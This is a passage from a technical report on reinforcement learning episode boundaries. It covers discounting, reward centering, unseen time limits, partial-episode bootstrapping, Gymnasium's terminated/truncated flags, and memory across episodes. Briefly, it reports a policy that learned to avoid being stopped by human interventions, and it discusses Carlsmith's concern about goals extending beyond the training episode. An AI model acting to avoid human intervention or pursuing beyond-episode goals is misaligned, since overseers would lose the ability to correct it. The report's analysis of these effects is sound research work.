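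One test of reward centering used Q-learning on a queue of jobs with no resets. At each step the agent sees how many servers are free and accepts or rejects a job worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. Without centering, the learned values were about 27 at γ = 0.9, 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999. They should have grown about tenfold with each increase in γ, so the estimates at γ = 0.999 were probably still rising when training ended. With centering, the learned values never exceeded 0.51. Performance without centering got worse at high γ, but with centering it kept improving up to γ = 1 over a wide range of settings.

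Q-learning learns about the best policy it knows while acting partly at random, so a running average of the rewards it receives measures the wrong policy. In one test with seven states in a row, the running average settled near 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. Naik and colleagues therefore adjusted r̄, the estimate of the average reward, with the same error signal that updates the values. When Wan and colleagues tried this on larger tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games, it improved or maintained performance. A very high γ still did some harm, but much less than before.

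OpenAI Five's rewards included a similar adjustment. The designers subtracted the opposing team's rewards from each team's own, and the agent played 80 per cent of its games against the latest version of itself. Its average reward must have been close to zero in those games, which may be one reason longer horizons caused it less trouble.

Average-reward methods go a step further and drop the discount altogether. They look for the policy with the highest long-run average,

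r(π) = lim (1/n) × (expected sum of the first n rewards), as n goes to infinity

which gives a reward tomorrow the same weight as a reward now. The values these methods learn are the ṽ(s) above. Reward centering with γ = 1 learns the same values, so the two approaches meet there.

Neither method applies directly to an episodic task. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average reward of −1 turns every reward into 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

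Centering changes the best move on the five squares. An agent that always goes right earns one coin every three moves, an average of 1/3 per move. With that average subtracted from each reward, the five moves from square 1 to the coin total 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, while dropping off the left-hand end gives −1/3. Ignoring discounting, the agent should drop off, as it did without the terminal flag. The updates don't include later coins in the value of dropping off, but centering subtracts a third of a coin for every move, which is what the agent would earn in the same time in other games.

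### A goal or an aid to learning

In some tasks, later rewards really are worth less. Suppose a task has a 1 per cent chance of ending for good after each step. The probability that it is still running k steps later is 0.99ᵏ, and it lasts 100 steps on average. Maximising the expected total reward from that task means using γ = 0.99, so the discount is part of the goal.

Designers of game agents generally used the discount factor to help the algorithm learn, not as part of their goal. The controller in Agent57 compared discount factors by the undiscounted score they led to, and Berner and colleagues wanted to win at Dota 2. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats the usual discounted update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted objective. Researchers have traditionally explained discounting as a trade-off in which the agent neglects some distant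 consequences in exchange for less noisy estimates.

An aid to learning still affects which rewards the agent learns to prefer, even if its designers judge it by the total score.

In policy-gradient methods, the usual code does not follow the discounted goal either, as Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, point out. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises an objective fastest. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, it is the expected value of

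Σ γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected discounted return after taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes that action more probable. The discount appears both inside Q and as the outer factor γᵗ, which shrinks the update for decisions late in the episode.

Programmers usually leave out the outer factor. If they kept it, an Atari agent with γ = 0.99 would learn almost nothing from what it did after the first minute, because decision 900 would have a weight of about 0.0001. Without it, the algorithm trains each decision as if the episode began there, so the 100-step horizon always starts at the current decision.

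Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, the predecessor of Stable-Baselines3, and found that all eight omitted the outer discount factor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers acknowledged the omission. They also proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective.

The proof uses a game with two decisions. The agent first chooses whether to go on or stop and, if it goes on, whether to take a coin. Let p be the probability of going on and q the probability of then taking the coin, each controlled by its own weight. The expected undiscounted return is pq, and the discounted return is γpq. The usual update trains the first decision as if the coin were worth γ and the second as if it were worth 1. If this update were the gradient of some objective, changing the first weight would affect the second weight's update as much as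 changing the second weight affects the first weight's update. These effects differ by a factor of γ, so the update is not the gradient of any objective.

A second example shows that this can lead training to a bad policy. The agent has one weight that sets the probability of choosing action 1 over action 2 in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 point and action 2 loses 1. In the second, action 1 loses 2 points but leads to a gain of 100, while action 2 earns 2 points but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing action 1 earns 99 points in total and gives the better first reward. But if γ = 0, the update counts only immediate rewards, and the 2-point rewards in the second state outweigh the 1-point rewards in the first. Training pushes the agent towards always choosing action 2, which loses 99 points and is the worst policy by both total reward and first reward. Nota and Thomas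 say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher when episodes are long.

These are constructed cases, and the revision of October 2026 limits the theorem to the plain update, summed over an episode under the current policy. The theorem does not settle how complete algorithms such as PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, behave with their additional steps. Nota and Thomas also acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice, and they leave open why.

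## Time limits that the agent cannot see

Discounting shrinks later rewards gradually, whereas a step limit removes them all at once, and the agent usually cannot tell when the limit will come. If the five-square game stops after 20 moves, square 4 looks the same to the agent on move 2 as on move 20.

Suppose the counter goes from square 4 to square 5 on move 20, and the limit then stops the game. If the learning algorithm treats this as a termination, the target for the move is its reward, 0. When the same move happens earlier in a game, the target is 0.9, because square 5 is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The algorithm keeps a single estimate for moving right from square 4, so it pulls that estimate towards 0 in some games and 0.9 in others. The estimate settles in between, depending on how often the limit falls on that move.

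A time limit that the agent cannot see causes state aliasing, where two different situations look identical because the agent's input leaves something out. Pardo and colleagues describe a task with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the environment. Each action moves the agent to the next copy, and an action in the last copy ends the episode. An agent without a clock cannot tell the copies apart, so the limit looks to it like a random chance that the episode will end from any state. That chance depends on how the agent behaves, so the rules of the environment seem to change as its policy changes. For example, if the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, the chance of ending there is 1/T per step, but if it always leaves at once, the chance is zero.

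### Jumping at the last moment

Pardo and colleagues devised a game, the Last Moment problem, in which the clock is all that matters. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. State B is a trap with no exit, and every step there costs 1 point. The game ends after T steps. With T = 5 and no discounting, the outcome depends only on when the agent jumps:

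| Step of the jump | Steps spent in the trap | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

An agent that knows the remaining time can learn to stay for four steps and jump on the fifth. An agent without a clock receives the same input at every step in state A, so it has to use the same jump probability each time. If it always jumps, it loses 3 points. If it jumps at random, the occasional well-timed jump does not make up for the early ones, so its best policy is to stay put and score 0. Pardo and colleagues state that staying put is best for every time limit T above 1, but T = 2 is an exception, because jumping with probability one half at each step earns 0.25 points on average.

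The best policy depends on the time remaining, which is not in the agent's input, so neither more training nor a more accurate value function would help.

### Two goals and three steps

In a second game, the lack of a clock causes problems during training. The agent starts on a random cell of a grid with a 50-point goal in the top-right corner and a 20-point goal in the bottom-left. It loses 1 point for each move and none for staying still, and the game ends when it reaches a goal or after three steps. The agent can play well without a clock by walking to a goal if it starts within three moves of one and staying where it is otherwise.

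Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on it with tabular Q-learning and γ = 0.99. The standard agent has no clock and treats the limit as a termination. The second agent, which they call time-aware, has a separate table of values for each number of steps remaining. If t steps have already passed, its target is

target = r, if the episode ends for any reason

target = r + γV(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

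The third agent uses partial-episode bootstrapping. It has no clock, but its target ignores the limit:

target = r, if the episode ends in a termination

target = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit

For the standard agent, a cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 49. From any cell not next to a goal, the current step is equally likely to be the last, second-last or third-last of the episode, so the target leaves out the next cell's value one time in three. Such a cell is worth −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell). Applying this repeatedly gives the first column of values below. The other columns follow from the targets above, for cells far from the 20-point goal.

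| Moves from the 50-point goal | Standard agent | Time-aware agent, three steps left | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 43.1 |

The standard agent's values are wrong for both versions of the task. A cell four moves from the goal is worth nothing in a three-step episode, yet the agent values it at 12, because value spreads outwards from cells that are within reach of the goal. The standard agent always heads for the closest goal, whereas the time-aware agent does so only if it has time to get there and otherwise stays still.

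The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learns to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere, which is the best policy in a game without a time limit. It assigns a higher value to walking up to 23 moves to the 50-point goal than to stepping onto an adjacent 20-point goal. No training episode lasted longer than three steps, so the agent never made such a walk in one episode. It learned the value by combining short stretches of experience that started in different places.

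### Robots with a clock and robots without

Pardo and colleagues then tested both methods on simulated robots, using PPO. To give the agent a clock, they added the remaining time, scaled between −1 and 1, as a single input to the network. They compared agents with and without this input on 19 control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, training each agent ten times per task. Episodes ended after 1,000 steps, or after 50 in one task.

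With γ = 0.99, the two agents often improved at the same rate at first, but then the agent without a clock levelled off, as happened on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. A bad walker usually falls over long before the limit of 1,000 steps. As it improves, more of its episodes end at the limit, and the conflicting targets start to matter. With γ = 1, the agent without a clock often diverged, because its targets for identical-looking states could differ by the whole undiscounted sum of the remaining rewards.

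The clock also changed the robots' behavior. Hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. With episodes of 300 steps, the agent with a clock hopped normally until just before the end, then threw itself forward to gain a little more distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The agent without a clock never learned the dive, and with γ = 1 it sometimes stood still and collected the reward for staying upright.

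A dive is the right solution if the designers want the greatest distance in 300 steps, but a bad one if they want a robot that can keep hopping. For the second aim, Pardo and colleagues limited training episodes to 300 steps and let test episodes run for up to a million. Agents with partial-episode bootstrapping did much better on Hopper and the two-legged walker than standard agents, even those trained on 1,000-step episodes. With training episodes of only 200 steps, about a second and a half of simulated time, the hopper still learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

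"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" also describes a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and the target then moves somewhere else. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually just enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one.

Treating the limit as a termination also causes problems for algorithms that train on stored experience, such as DQN. The chance of reaching the limit from a given state changes with the policy, so old transitions no longer reflect the agent's current chance of termination. On a grid with a 200-step limit, Q-learning performed much worse with larger replay buffers. When it bootstrapped at the limit instead, it learned faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

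*Learning to Locomote* (2020) later tested the same correction on walking robots and reported significant improvements. The gains were largest for a four-legged robot and a running robot, which reached the 1,000-step limit most easily.

Many agents still did well without a clock, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some limits were so long that agents rarely reached them. A low γ shrinks the difference between the conflicting targets. The input can also contain clues to the time, such as how far the robot has travelled, and a recurrent network might track the time in its working memory.

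### Time caps in Atari and move caps in AlphaZero

Atari researchers mostly capped games at either five minutes, as Machado and colleagues did, or 30 minutes, as in Rainbow and IQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* points out that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro the agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and is six times higher under the longer cap. It also notes that several strong agents had almost identical scores on some games because they had all reached the highest score possible in 30 minutes.

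To measure the effect, the researchers scored the same Rainbow agents after five minutes, after 30 minutes and with no limit. The median score over 58 games rose from 2.35 to 2.61 to 2.83 per cent of the human world record, and the number of games in which the agent beat the record rose from zero to one to three. The median rose only slightly because most games ended early or were going badly anyway.

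One proposal is to remove the cap on game length and stop a game only after five minutes without any reward. The cap was originally meant to ensure that a few games ended, since without it an agent that never serves in Tennis can stand still forever. But the agent cannot see the new limit either, because the screen does not show how long it has been since the last reward.

A cap can also change the best way to play. *Atari-5* (2022) gives the example of Demon Attack, a shooting game, and compares a limit of 108,000 frames (30 minutes) with one of 400,000 frames (nearly two hours). The shorter limit makes it worth taking risks to score quickly, while the longer one makes survival more important. An agent that sees only the screen cannot play safely at first and then take risks in the last minute, unless something on the screen indicates the time. With γ = 0.99, however, the cap should affect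 only the last few seconds of play, even for an agent with a clock.

*AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, runs each test for a fixed 30 seconds and resets the game immediately if it ends early. It reports that scores from full games depended heavily on how much risk the prompt led a model to take, which also determined how long the test lasted.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero's games also had a maximum length, based on the typical length of a game. In chess and shogi, the network's input included a count of the moves played, but in Go it did not.

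| Game | What happens at the cap | Counters in the agent's input |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Play stops and the score stands | None |
| Chess | The game is a draw | Total moves, and moves without progress |
| Shogi | The game is a draw | Total moves |
| Go | The rules score the board as it stands | None |

The chess network needs the second counter because the rules it was given make a game a draw after 50 moves without progress. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) lists the same two counters in the network's input. The total count gives the moves played, not the moves remaining, but Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies. A chess network could therefore learn that a winning position is worth less when too few moves remain to finish the game.

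In Go, the network could estimate only roughly how many moves had been played, from the number of stones on the board. This probably mattered less than it would have in chess, because a cap turns a winning chess position into a draw, while in Go the player who is ahead on the board at the cap still wins.

AlphaZero's training treated the cap on game length as a real end to the game, and the network learned to predict the resulting draw or final score. Pardo and colleagues would call the chess and shogi agents time-aware agents in a time-limited task.

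### From "done" to "terminated" and "truncated"

For years, the most widely used software for training environments, OpenAI's Gym (released in 2016), made it easy to confuse the two kinds of ending. After each step it returned a single flag called "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. A separate dictionary of extra information recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers did not know this or ignored it.

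The Farama Foundation, which took over Gym and now maintains its successor Gymnasium, replaced the "done" flag with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The *v0.25.0 Release notes*, which introduced the change, claimed that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms were incorrect because they treated "done" as termination. The *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* gives limited but suggestive evidence. In July 2022, the developers checked the top four Google results for a DQN tutorial and found that only one handled the difference between termination and truncation correctly.

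Gym's maintainers considered less disruptive designs, such as a flag that behaved like the old one but carried extra information. They rejected these because old code would have kept running without errors, so programmers would have had no reason to correct it. Since version 0.26, code written for the old interface no longer works unless the programmer changes it or adds a compatibility layer. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows programmers how to bootstrap after a truncation but not after a termination.

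*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that has to complete a set number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the car can cross the line so fast that it would crash just afterwards. If it is a truncation, the car is trained to drive as if the race continued, so it takes the last lap more carefully and loses a little time. The paper also notes that a limit built into the task counts as a termination, and that the agent's input then has to include the time, which an optional Gymnasium wrapper can add.

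By 2026, bootstrapping at time limits was common practice. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and time limits the most consequential implementation detail. That seems too strong in general, because the distinction matters little for agents that rarely reach the limit.

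In the robot navigation study by Wang and colleagues, reaching the 200-step limit caused a reset but did not set the termination flag, so the target still included the value of the next state.

A wrongly marked ending can change behaviour even when no reward is involved. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies how to improve an existing policy using the moments when a human expert steps in to stop it. In one test, the researchers marked each stop as a termination and set the reward from the interventions to zero everywhere. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. The method gives the policy credit for staying close to its original behaviour, and a termination removes all future credit, so avoiding the stop outweighed everything else. The researchers therefore treat a stop as a truncation.

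### Where such an agent's episode ends

An agent that has no memory and cannot observe or infer the time behaves the same way in a given state whether it is on the first step or the last. It cannot represent how many steps remain, so it cannot pursue a goal "until the episode ends". The time limit affects the agent only through training, where it distorts the value estimates. Partial-episode bootstrapping removes most of this effect.

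Carlsmith raises a related uncertainty about more capable systems. He defines an episode as a span of calendar time, but a model might track time in its own units, such as simulated steps, which do not correspond neatly to hours and minutes. He thinks this makes goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. The hopper with a clock is a small example of a system that counts in its own units, since its 300 steps are the same whether the simulator runs quickly or slowly.

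Partial-episode bootstrapping trains the agent on rewards that it never receives. Suppose the hopper earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. On the last step before the limit, it can earn 3 points by diving, but it is then certain to fall immediately afterwards. With γ = 0.99, an upright position is worth 100 points to a robot that can hop forever. If the limit counts as an ending, the target is 3 for diving and 1 for staying upright. With bootstrapping, the target is still 3 for diving but 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 for staying upright. Training then pushes the agent to give up 2 points it would have received, in return for 99 points that it can't collect because the episode resets.

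The agent predicts those 99 points from real experience. The hopper's position at step 200 looks much like its position at step 40 of another episode, and the value function has learned from the rewards that followed step 40. State aliasing misled the standard agent, but it is useful here because the two situations are the same if the time limit isn't part of the task. The prediction can be poor if the agent never visits similar states during training with time left in the episode, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

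Carlsmith's account of the incentivized episode leads to two different answers in this case. The episode extends past the time limit if it is defined by what training penalises, since a dive is penalised for what would have happened next. It ends at the limit under his causal test, which leaves out predicted consequences, because the robot never falls. When a supervisor rewards an action for coins expected later, the coins may still arrive, but the reset prevents the hopper from ever receiving its later rewards.

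The causal test is more useful for asking whether training could reward influence over real events after the episode, because nothing the hopper does at step 200 affects anything after the reset. The first test is the better guide to behaviour, because someone who saw only how the hopper moved at step 200 would conclude that it was preparing for step 201.

Designers can make the two answers agree by letting the episode run past its time limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) continues some episodes beyond their nominal limit so that the returns for earlier steps include the real rewards that follow. The extension is long enough that the discounted reward still missing is below a chosen tolerance. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is 1 point, this takes about 460 extra steps. The later rewards then causally affect the update,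 and the incentivized episode is longer on either test.

Both methods treat the time beyond the limit as a continuation of the same task. The value V(s′) estimates what the agent would earn by continuing from the state it is in, with no reset. It includes nothing from the next episode, and Pardo and colleagues are careful never to give the agent a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. A hopper trained this way learns to be upright when the limit comes, but it gets no credit for anything that would make its next trial easier.

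A common programming mistake brings the next episode into the target. Software that runs many copies of an environment at once often resets each copy automatically to save time, so the observation it returns after a truncation may be the first one of the next episode. *Design Decisions*, the documentation for the reinforcement learning library gxm, warns that bootstrapping from this observation uses the value of a completely unrelated state. The library therefore keeps the true last observation separately.

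If the hopper's designers made this mistake, and the starting position is also worth 100, the target on the last step would be about 102 for diving and 100 for staying upright. The estimate from the next episode is the same whatever position the robot ends in, so the agent cannot learn from it how to improve the next episode, and using it removes the reason to stay upright.

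## What the agent remembers from one episode to the next

The agent is the remaining possible link between one game and the next, because the environment and the learning target normally don't connect them. Its software keeps several kinds of records, but few of them both survive the reset and affect the next action.

| Record | At a reset | Can the policy use it to choose an action? |
|---|---|---|
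| Frame stack, the last few screens | Disappears | Yes |
| Hidden state, the working memory of a recurrent network | Disappears | Yes |
| Weights | Remain | Yes, they turn its input into action probabilities |
| Replay buffer, a store of past steps | Remains | No, only training uses it |
| Optimizer state, running averages that set the size of weight updates | Remains | No |
| Lifelong novelty estimates | Remain | Only through a bonus added to the reward |
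| Saved emulator states | Remain | No, but they can set where the next run begins |

The last two rows apply only to agents with special exploration methods. In an ordinary game agent, the weights are the only thing that both carries over between games and helps choose moves.

### What the policy can respond to

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, write a recurrent agent's action as a function of everything it has observed, done and earned since the software last cleared its hidden state. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied robot navigation.) Call that history

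hₜ = (x₀, a₀, r₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where x is an observation, a an action and r a reward. Let θ stand for the weights and B for everything that happened before the reset. Then

P(aₜ = a | hₜ, B, θ) = πθ(a | hₜ)

B does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose two copies of an agent have the same weights, and one has just lost 50 games of Pong while the other has won 50. If both see the same opening, they choose each action with the same probability. Their value estimates are the same too, so neither copy can expect to do better or worse because of how its last games went. (This assumes that both make random exploratory moves at the same rate, which designers often lower as training goes on.)

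The reset also makes the starting state independent of B, so the probability of the whole next episode is

P(next episode | B, θ) = μ(s₀) × Π πθ(aₜ | hₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where the product runs over the steps and p stands for the rules of the environment. With fixed weights, two successive games are as unrelated as two throws of a die. This requires both the environment's reset and the clearing of the hidden state. A block left wedged in the robot's tray can carry the past forward even to a robot with no memory, and training without resets relies on the environment to do this.

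Earlier games can affect the next one only through the weights θ, which combine the effects of thousands of games. When the software plays many games at once with the same weights, no game affects any other until the next update.

### From a quarter of a second to a whole game

DQN's input was the four most recent screens on which it had acted. A single screen of Pong shows where the ball is, but it takes several to show which way it is moving. At 15 decisions a second, four screens cover about a quarter of a second, so DQN had no record of what had happened a second earlier in the same game, let alone in the previous game. In Montezuma's Revenge, it could respond to having picked up a key only because the game displays the key on the screen.

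At a reset, the software empties the stack of recent screens or fills it with the new game's first screen. If a programmer forgot to do this, the agent's first three decisions would depend partly on screens from the previous game. After that, the old screens would be gone from the stack.

A recurrent network can hold information for much longer, because it updates its hidden state at every step and passes it on to the next. R2D2, Agent57's predecessor, trained such a network on short sequences from the middle of old games, which it kept in a replay buffer. The network needed a hidden state to start each sequence from, so R2D2 saved one with the sequence, then ran the network over the first part of the sequence to bring that state up to date before training on the rest. A saved hidden state could stay in the buffer long after its game had ended, but R2D2 used it only for training. No sequence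 ran from one game into the next, and the agent began each new game with an empty hidden state.

OpenAI Five's network had a hidden state of 4,096 units that lasted through a 45-minute game of Dota 2. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* found evidence in these hidden states that the agent was planning towards goals within the current game, such as destroying a building, minutes before it reached them.

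OpenAI also tested what an agent loses when its hidden state is erased. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a policy trained in simulation, where the cube's size and weight, the strength of gravity and other properties varied at random. The policy did not receive these values, so it had to work out from experience what sort of cube it was holding. The researchers simulated 10,000 runs of 50 cube flips each and erased the policy's hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips.

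In undisturbed runs, the first flip took longest, and the time per flip gradually fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. After each memory erasure, the time per flip jumped, then fell again as the policy relearned the cube. The jump was smaller than the delay at the start of a run, and the policy rarely failed after it, because the cube was already well placed in the hand. The averages include only runs that reached 50 flips, because otherwise runs with difficult cubes would have dropped out early, making even a policy that learned nothing seem to improve.

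In another test, the researchers kept the hidden state but changed the physics in the middle of a run. The policy then failed more often than when they erased the hidden state, probably because it was acting on what it had learned about the old cube. This is a good reason to clear the hidden state when the next episode uses a different cube.

They also trained a small separate network to guess, from the hidden state alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. It did little better than chance at the start of a run, but within 120 steps, about 10 seconds, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. For the cube's mass, it was right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. The hidden state contained information about the current cube, which the policy had to gather again in every run.

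### Remembering, predicting and keeping count

An agent remembers earlier episodes if what happened in them changes how it acts now. This is different from two abilities it is easily confused with. An agent predicts later episodes if its value estimates include rewards from them. It knows which episode it is in only if it has an input or a memory that distinguishes, for example, game 10 from game 11.

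An agent can have any of these without the others. On the five squares, the agent trained without a terminal flag included coins from later games in its estimates, but it had no memory and could not tell one game from another. If a designer added the game number to the input of a network with no hidden state, the agent could tell which game it was playing but would not remember earlier ones.

Classical agents usually had none of the three. Researchers have since built agents with one or more of them, and these agents show more clearly what the reset prevented.

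### Keeping the hidden state for several episodes

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) changed when the software clears the hidden state. They drew a task at random, such as a maze, and let the agent play several episodes of it. The environment reset after each episode, but the software cleared the hidden state only when a new task began. They call a block of episodes on the same task a trial, and this report uses the word the same way from here on.

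The network's input at each step included its last action, the reward for it and the termination flag, so the network could tell when an episode had ended and how well it had gone. Training aimed to increase the discounted reward over the whole trial, so a reward in the second episode counted towards the return of an action in the first. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as two kinds of learning at different speeds. The weights change only once every several episodes, while the hidden state adapts within the trial.

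In the maze test, the agent saw only a first-person view. It earned 1 point for reaching a target, lost 0.04 points per step, and lost a little extra for hitting a wall. It trained on small mazes with two episodes per trial, and the researchers tested it on new mazes with up to five episodes in each. The table gives the average number of steps the agent took to reach the target.

| Episode in the trial | Small maze | Large maze |
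|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

In a small maze, the agent's route in the second episode was 13 steps shorter on average than in the first, which saved about half a point of reward. The improvement could only have come from the agent's hidden state, because the environment had reset and the weights had not changed. The agent did not improve further after the second episode, and its training had never gone beyond two episodes. Sometimes it seemed to forget where the target was and searched again.

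Discounting continued across the reset. With γ = 0.99, the reward for reaching the target a second time, about 91 steps into the trial, still counted for 40 per cent of its full value at the first step.

Duan and colleagues also used bandit problems, which are rows of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown chances of paying out. Each pull is an episode of one step, and the agent has to find a good arm while collecting rewards. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, their agent collected 6.7 points on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method designed for this kind of problem, and 5.0 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9 against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When the researchers trained the same network to copy the Gittins index, it matched that method's score. So the network could hold the strategy in its hidden state, but reinforcement learning had not found it.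 Part of the reason may be that with γ = 0.99 an early pull gets little credit for rewards several hundred pulls later.

RL² moves the boundary from the end of the episode to the end of the trial. When a trial ends, the software clears the hidden state, draws a new task and stops adding up rewards, so the equations for hₜ still hold if the history starts at the beginning of the trial. In Carlsmith's terms, the intuitive episode is one run through the maze and the incentivized episode is two runs.

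### Paying early to earn later

A shorter second route does not show that the agent gave up anything in the first episode, since it was trying to reach the target then too. Wang and colleagues designed a bandit problem in which the best strategy requires giving up immediate reward. Of the first ten arms, nine give 1 point and one gives 5, and the position of the 5-point arm changes at random from trial to trial. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1 point, and the amount indicates which arm gives 5. For example, 0.2 points means that it is arm 2. Each trial has five pulls.

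On the first pull, an ordinary arm pays 1.4 points on average and the informative arm only 0.55. Whether the informative arm is worth pulling depends on what the agent can remember and on which rewards training counts:

| Memory between pulls | Rewards that count | Best first pull | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | An ordinary arm | 7 |
| Lasts all five pulls | The current pull only | An ordinary arm | 11 |
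| Lasts all five pulls | All five pulls | The informative arm | 20.55 |

Without a memory, the agent gets 1.4 points a pull on average, whatever the training signal. With a memory but no credit for later rewards, it tries ordinary arms one by one until it finds the best one, then keeps pulling it. Only an agent with both a memory and credit for later rewards pulls the informative arm first and then collects 5 points four times.

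Wang and colleagues' agent learned the third strategy. Thompson sampling, a widely used hand-designed method, searched arm by arm, like the agent in the second row. Wang and colleagues trained their agent with γ = 0.8, which still favours the sacrifice because the informative arm leads to a discounted return of 12.4 and the search to 6.8.

The same researchers adapted a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two objects, one with food under it. The agent saw the same two unfamiliar pictures for up to ten rounds, sometimes with their sides swapped. One picture earned 1 point and the other −1. The agent could only guess in the first round. From the second round on, trained agents always chose the rewarded picture, as Harlow's monkeys did after long practice. The researchers had fixed the weights before this test and used pictures that had not appeared in training.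 But training was unreliable. With the better of two network designs, 43 per cent of runs reached the highest possible score.

Performance on bandit problems fell to chance when the researchers removed the most recent reward from the network's input. A hidden state that lasts several episodes is of little use if the agent cannot observe how those episodes went.

Here too, the boundary is the end of the trial. The agent gives up points on the first pull to earn more on the next four, but nothing in training favours giving up points on the fifth pull to earn more in the next trial.

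### An agent that knows how many episodes are left

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same idea to a far larger set of tasks. The agent moved through simulated 3D rooms full of coloured objects, where hidden rules might turn two objects into a third or destroy both. An episode lasted between 10 and 40 seconds, and each training trial had one to six episodes of the same task. (The paper uses "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) The room reset after each episode, but the agent kept its memory, and discounting also continued across resets.

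The agent's input included the number of episodes left in the trial and the time left in the current one. It could therefore learn to experiment when several episodes remained and to stop in the last, much as the agent with a clock in the Last Moment problem learned when to jump. Within a trial, this agent had all three abilities: it remembered earlier episodes, its training counted rewards from later ones, and its input showed its position in the sequence.

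On more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks, the agent scored higher in its last episode when it had more episodes. One task required a black cube that did not exist at the start. Touching the right pair of objects together created the cube, and touching the wrong pair destroyed objects the agent needed. In early episodes the agent tried different pairs, and once it found the right pair, it created the cube again by a more efficient route. When given only one episode, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to use several episodes had not lowered its single-episode score.

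A plain recurrent network failed to adapt on these tasks. The successful versions could look back at stored records of earlier steps, and the main design covered about 1,800 steps, the length of the longest training trial (six episodes of 300 steps). Scores continued to improve in test trials of 13 episodes, more than twice as many as in training.

The researchers compared the agent with 100 human players on 30 tasks, and both improved at a similar rate with more attempts. The researchers could not clear a person's short-term memory between trials, so they gave each player only one trial per task, with a fixed number of episodes, and varied the order of the tasks to spread out whatever players carried over. The agent needed no such precautions, because its memory started empty in every trial. During training, its memory was therefore cleared at most four minutes after a trial began.

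### Copying a record of improvement

An agent can also learn to use earlier episodes without any reward for doing so. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many small tasks and saved the full record of play, from the poor early episodes to the good final ones. They then trained a transformer, a type of neural network that processes long sequences, to predict each action from the part of the record before it.

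In one task, an agent had 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 81 squares. The room looked the same every time, so the agent could learn where the goal was only from rewards in earlier episodes. With its weights fixed, the transformer improved from one episode to the next in new rooms, and it needed less experience than the algorithm whose records it had been trained to imitate. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to improve because its training records contained no examples of an agent improving.

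The transformer showed signs of learning when the record it received as input covered about one episode, and it needed two to four episodes for near-optimal results. If the record covers much less than one episode, the transformer has almost no access to earlier episodes, as with the classical agents.

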